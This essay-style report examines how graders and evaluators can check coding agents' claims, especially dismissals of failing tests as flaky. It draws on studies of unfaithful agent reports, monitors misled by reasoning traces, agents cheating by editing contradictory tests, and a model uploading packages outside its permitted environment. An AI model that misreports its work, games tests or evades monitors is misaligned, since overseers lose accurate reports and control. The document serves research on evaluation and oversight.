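Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that compares each claim in a report with the trajectory and cites the evidence for its verdict. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that installing some packages had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although installation normally creates it.

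A grader can also make mistakes when it cites evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron, in which one part searches the trajectory and the final files, then proposes a claim with a pointer to its source. A separate part opens the source and checks the claim. It compares exact values mechanically and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If an agent wrote "I confirmed that this test fails without my change" but never ran the test, there would be no command to point to, and the claim would fail.

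Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of records, one clean and one with a planted fault. It caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. The records came from personal-assistant jobs, so the rates may not hold for programming. In a separate test of 100 jobs, grading each job against about 26 requirements cost about $3, or $298 in total.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a grader that reads it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of security exercises in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the internet it had reached was simulated. A monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it read this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not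 described it. A grader could therefore judge the commands and outputs first, and read the reasoning separately.

### What a grader cannot settle

Twenty reruns will usually miss a flake that occurs in only 1% of runs. If all twenty pass, the grader should label the dismissal unverified rather than contradicted, to avoid penalising an agent that correctly identified a rare flake.

The conditions that caused a failure may also be gone. A slow server may have recovered, and a transcript may not have enough detail to rebuild the machine. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original environments from their transcripts, so they left a claim unresolved when the records were inconclusive. A grader can avoid some of these problems by saving the container and the full output, and by rerunning the test as soon as the agent stops.

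A small difference between machines can hide a failure from a grader. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes a test that passed on a developer's machine and failed twice in CI. The developer's machine used version 24 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and CI used version 26. The test failed if two steps happened within the same millisecond, and only the newer version was fast enough for that. A grader that reran the test on version 24 would have kept seeing it pass.

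Forty runs of the checkout test, at up to 30 seconds each, take up to 20 minutes. In FeatureArc, about 12% of attempts ended in a dismissal, so checking every dismissal this way would add about two and a half minutes per attempt on average. That is practical for a benchmark, but it could add a lot of computing time in training, where a company might check only a random sample of dismissals.

A grader with limited time could start with the most confident reports. Among the reports in *AgentSWE* on building or improving an agent, the records contradicted nine, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. People could review the cases that remain unclear. A grading model could help choose them by marking each verdict that was a "tough call", as the model that graded sessions for Zhang did.

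### A test with known answers

Grading an agent's real work shows how often its claims hold up, but the true cause of a failure often remains unknown. An evaluator can avoid this problem by planting failures with known causes.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) similarly changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. In large projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with directly contradictory tests. To confirm that the tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on both the original solution and the unchanged code. They discarded any that passed, which removed 3.4% of one type of altered test and 8.8% of the other.

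An evaluation of dismissals would need both real faults and flakes, so that an agent couldn't do well by treating every failure the same way. The evaluator could build 50 pairs of tasks in which the same test fails with the same error. For example, both tasks in a pair could give the agent a half-finished gift-card change to the shop's code and a checkout test that times out. In one task, the test times out because the practice server stalls at random, whatever version of the code is running. In the other, it times out because the gift-card change contains a bug that makes the checkout hang. Some of the planted bugs should be intermittent, so that the agent can't identify a flake from one passing rerun.

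An evaluator could collect real flaky tests from CI logs, as Gültekin and colleagues did. The evaluator would make each test fail the first time the agent runs it, then let it fail at its usual rate on later runs.

Before using the tasks, the evaluator should run every test many times on both versions to confirm that the planted regressions raise the failure rate and the flakes do not. The evaluator should also show the error logs alone to a separate model. If that model correctly distinguishes flakes from regressions much more than half the time, the logs reveal the answer.

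Suppose two agents each face 50 flakes and 50 regressions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Flakes dismissed (correct) | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Regressions dismissed (wrong) | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Dismissal rate | 78% | 45% |
| Share of dismissals that are true | 62% | 89% |
| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 85% |

Agent A recognises more flakes than agent B but misses six times as many regressions, so its dismissals are weaker evidence that a failure is flaky. If a team puts the chance of a regression at 20%, a dismissal by agent A multiplies the odds of a regression by 0.60/0.96 and lowers the chance to about 14%. A dismissal by agent B multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.80 and lowers the chance to about 3%.

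The dismissal rate alone would not show this. An agent that dismissed 45% of failures at random would match agent B's rate, but its dismissals would be worthless. The rate also depends on the project. If 90% of failures were flakes, agent B would dismiss 73% of all failures without changing its behaviour, and a perfect agent would dismiss 90%. FeatureArc's high dismissal rate is therefore not enough to judge its agents.

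Agent B misses 25 fewer regressions than agent A but carries out 8 more needless investigations. That makes B the better agent if a missed regression does more than about a third as much harm as a needless investigation. The evaluator should also record which dismissals followed a check, and count "I don't know why this failed" separately, since it leaves the question open for somebody else.

### Telling an honest error from a rationalisation

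A wrong dismissal in this evaluation could still be an honest mistake. Graders can't judge the motive from visible reasoning alone, because a model can leave out what influenced it or write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached for another reason. For example, Anthropic first said its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later regretted making such a strong claim based only on the models' stated beliefs.

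To test the motive, an evaluator can keep the code, error output and test history the same and change what the agent gains by dismissing the failure. In one version of the task, the agent can finish only if the checkout test passes or the agent explains the failure. In another, it can finish regardless of the test result. The evaluator should ask for a verdict before any further runs, since even an honest agent may investigate more thoroughly when a test matters more.

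The evaluator can also show the failure to a fresh copy of the model, in a new conversation with no task to finish. Anthropic used a similar method when it investigated whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each command output from the incident to separate copies, which judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

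The gap suggests that the model's situation affected how it read the evidence, but the comparison was uneven. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself, and in 27% of cases its reasoning did not address it. The original model had also been told it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to suspect a simulation. A test of dismissals should ask both copies the same question and give both the same facts about the change.

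A model can also judge its own work too leniently even when it gains nothing by doing so. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for real bug reports and rate their correctness. In a new conversation, a model rated a working patch higher than a broken one 99% of the time. When it rated the patch in the same reply that contained the patch, the figure fell to 89%. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work, and merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

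An evaluator therefore needs three versions of each case to distinguish this leniency from a bias toward finishing the task. The invented figures below show how often an agent might call a regression flaky.

| Test blocks the job | Test doesn't block the job | Fresh copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The evidence misleads the model, or it repeats a learned phrase |
| 60% | 58% | 20% | The model is lenient about its own work |
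| 60% | 22% | 20% | The model dismisses the failure because that lets it finish |

Only the last pattern is good evidence of rationalisation. The planted regressions may make rationalisation harder to find, because the agent did not write the faulty code. Evaluators could add cases in which the agent broke something itself, after confirming the fault with their own runs.

An evaluator can also change the evidence and watch what the agent does. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. But this had little effect on its actions, and it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, as it had before. An unambiguous message that the host was real did stop it from uploading the package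 by its original route. At the shop, an evaluator could add a line to the error output that points to the gift-card code. If the agent admits its change might be responsible but finishes anyway, it probably isn't basing its decision to finish on the evidence.

Anthropic also found this behaviour when training Mythos 5. A classifier model flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes for biased reasoning, depending on the stage of training. About a tenth of the flagged episodes involved explaining away failures, which implies a rate of roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of all episodes. In one example, Mythos 5 could not work out why a test failed and dismissed the failure as an unrelated flake. The classifier looked for cases where the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it, so it would miss an agent that wrote "flaky" without showing any such reasoning.

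### Rewarding a checked claim

A reward based only on hidden tests does not depend on what the agent reports. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the work. To test such a score, they propose keeping the work the same and comparing an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much. The work should get the same credit each time, and the accurate report should score highest.

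A company would do better to reward an agent for claims that match the grader's own test runs than for making a baseline run before it dismisses a failure. Rewarding the baseline run would be the simplest change, but the agent could learn to run the test, ignore the result and write the same dismissal as before.

The agent could also state a probability. Let *p* be the stated probability that a failure is flaky, and let *o* be 1 if the failure turns out to be flaky and 0 if it is a regression. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is

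(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability of "flaky" | Penalty if it is a flake | Penalty if it is a regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually assigns to a flake. If it assigns 70%, reporting 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.95 gives about 0.27 and reporting 0.50 gives 0.25.

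The score also rewards useful checks. A run that settles the question removes an expected penalty of 0.21 for an agent that is 70% sure, but only about 0.02 for one that is already 98% sure. With even a small penalty for each run, the agent would check uncertain cases and skip pointless reruns.

An agent can get a good Brier score without investigating any failures. If 90% of the failures in training are flakes, an agent that always gives a 0.90 probability of a flake will have an average penalty of only 0.09. The company should therefore compare each agent's score with the score from that strategy, and include plenty of real regressions in training.

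Harsh penalties can make an agent afraid to call a true flake. Suppose a correct dismissal earns *a*, a false one loses *b*, and leaving the failure unresolved earns nothing. Dismissing pays only if the agent's confidence is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a correct dismissal earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure before it dismisses a failure. If a correct dismissal earns nothing, the agent should never dismiss a failure. It might then start changing sound code to make flaky tests pass, much as agents in FixedBench changed code that needed no repair. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

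Training a model on scenarios too close to an evaluation also makes the evaluation less useful for detecting misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like a test in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means. Examples of the right behaviour lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test from 22% to 15%, and examples that also explained the reasons lowered it to about 3%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

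Training the model on conversations where it advised users about ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. This suggests that a company should teach a coding agent why dismissing a failing test without checking is harmful, as well as show it many baseline runs. The company should also keep some kinds of failure out of training. For example, it could test an agent trained on timeouts with order-dependent tests or missing packages, to see whether the agent learned to check claims or only to handle timeouts.

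Anthropic has also trained models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them only for accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. When it gave more of this training to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, the model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1. Anthropic had left some of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake, and does not think they were particularly responsible for the laziness. A similar task could include a test that the agent cannot fix, and reward a report that leaves the cause open.

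### Rules for a team

Teams that use coding agents can apply the same ideas without training a model. They could instruct the agent to claim only what its evidence supports.

| Evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| No baseline run | Make one before dismissing anything |
| The same error keeps appearing on the old code | Report a pre-existing failure, with the number of runs |
| CI lists the test as flaky with the same error, and the test runs no changed code | Make a baseline run and a rerun, then report a known flake |
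| The test runs changed code | Compare failure rates on both versions, or ask a person to review |
| The cause is still unclear | Report the failure as unresolved |

The list of known flakes should come from CI, because an agent that guesses from a test's name or code has little evidence. Maddila and colleagues describe a Meta program that sorts test failures and identifies the intermittent ones by sampling test results and analysing past results. The engineer who reviews the agent's repair can see the agent's trajectory and the test results.

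The agent should run the same commands as CI, on the same software versions, and copy the test program's summary line into its report. Holloran adopted this rule after an agent reported that the tests had passed, then admitted that it had read only the end of the output. A team can quickly compare the line with CI's record. Holloran doesn't report how much the rule reduced false claims.

Further investigation is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault exceeds the cost of investigating divided by the cost of letting the fault through. The same threshold applies when a developer decides whether to ignore a failure. Suppose an engineer's investigation costs the shop $50 and a broken checkout would cost $5,000. The threshold is then 1%, so a dismissal by agent B, which leaves a 3% chance of a regression, is not enough to close the case. If the worst outcome were a misplaced icon costing $200,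 the threshold would be 25%, and the shop could accept a dismissal from either agent.

A baseline run is much cheaper. If it costs 50 cents and has a 50% chance of exposing a broken checkout, it is worth running whenever the chance of a regression is above 0.02%. The shop therefore has little reason to make exceptions to the rule that every dismissal needs a baseline run.

None of these studies measured the effect of requiring a baseline run, but some tested related rules. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones that told agents to stop and explain any faulty test. On short programming problems, the strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. They helped less in large projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

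Letting agents end the job by flagging it for a person had a larger effect in those projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. This supports allowing an agent to report a failure as unresolved, although the models are old and cheating on a test is different from dismissing one as flaky.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for agents that could hand a task back and resume it later. Unsupported claims of verification fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs during the first phase. Over the complete runs, including the resumed work, they rose from 22 to 32, though this difference could be due to chance. A team that adopts a baseline rule should therefore check final reports as well as early ones. It could run the planted evaluation with and without the rule, and count the regressions that agents dismiss and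 the flaky failures they no longer recognise.
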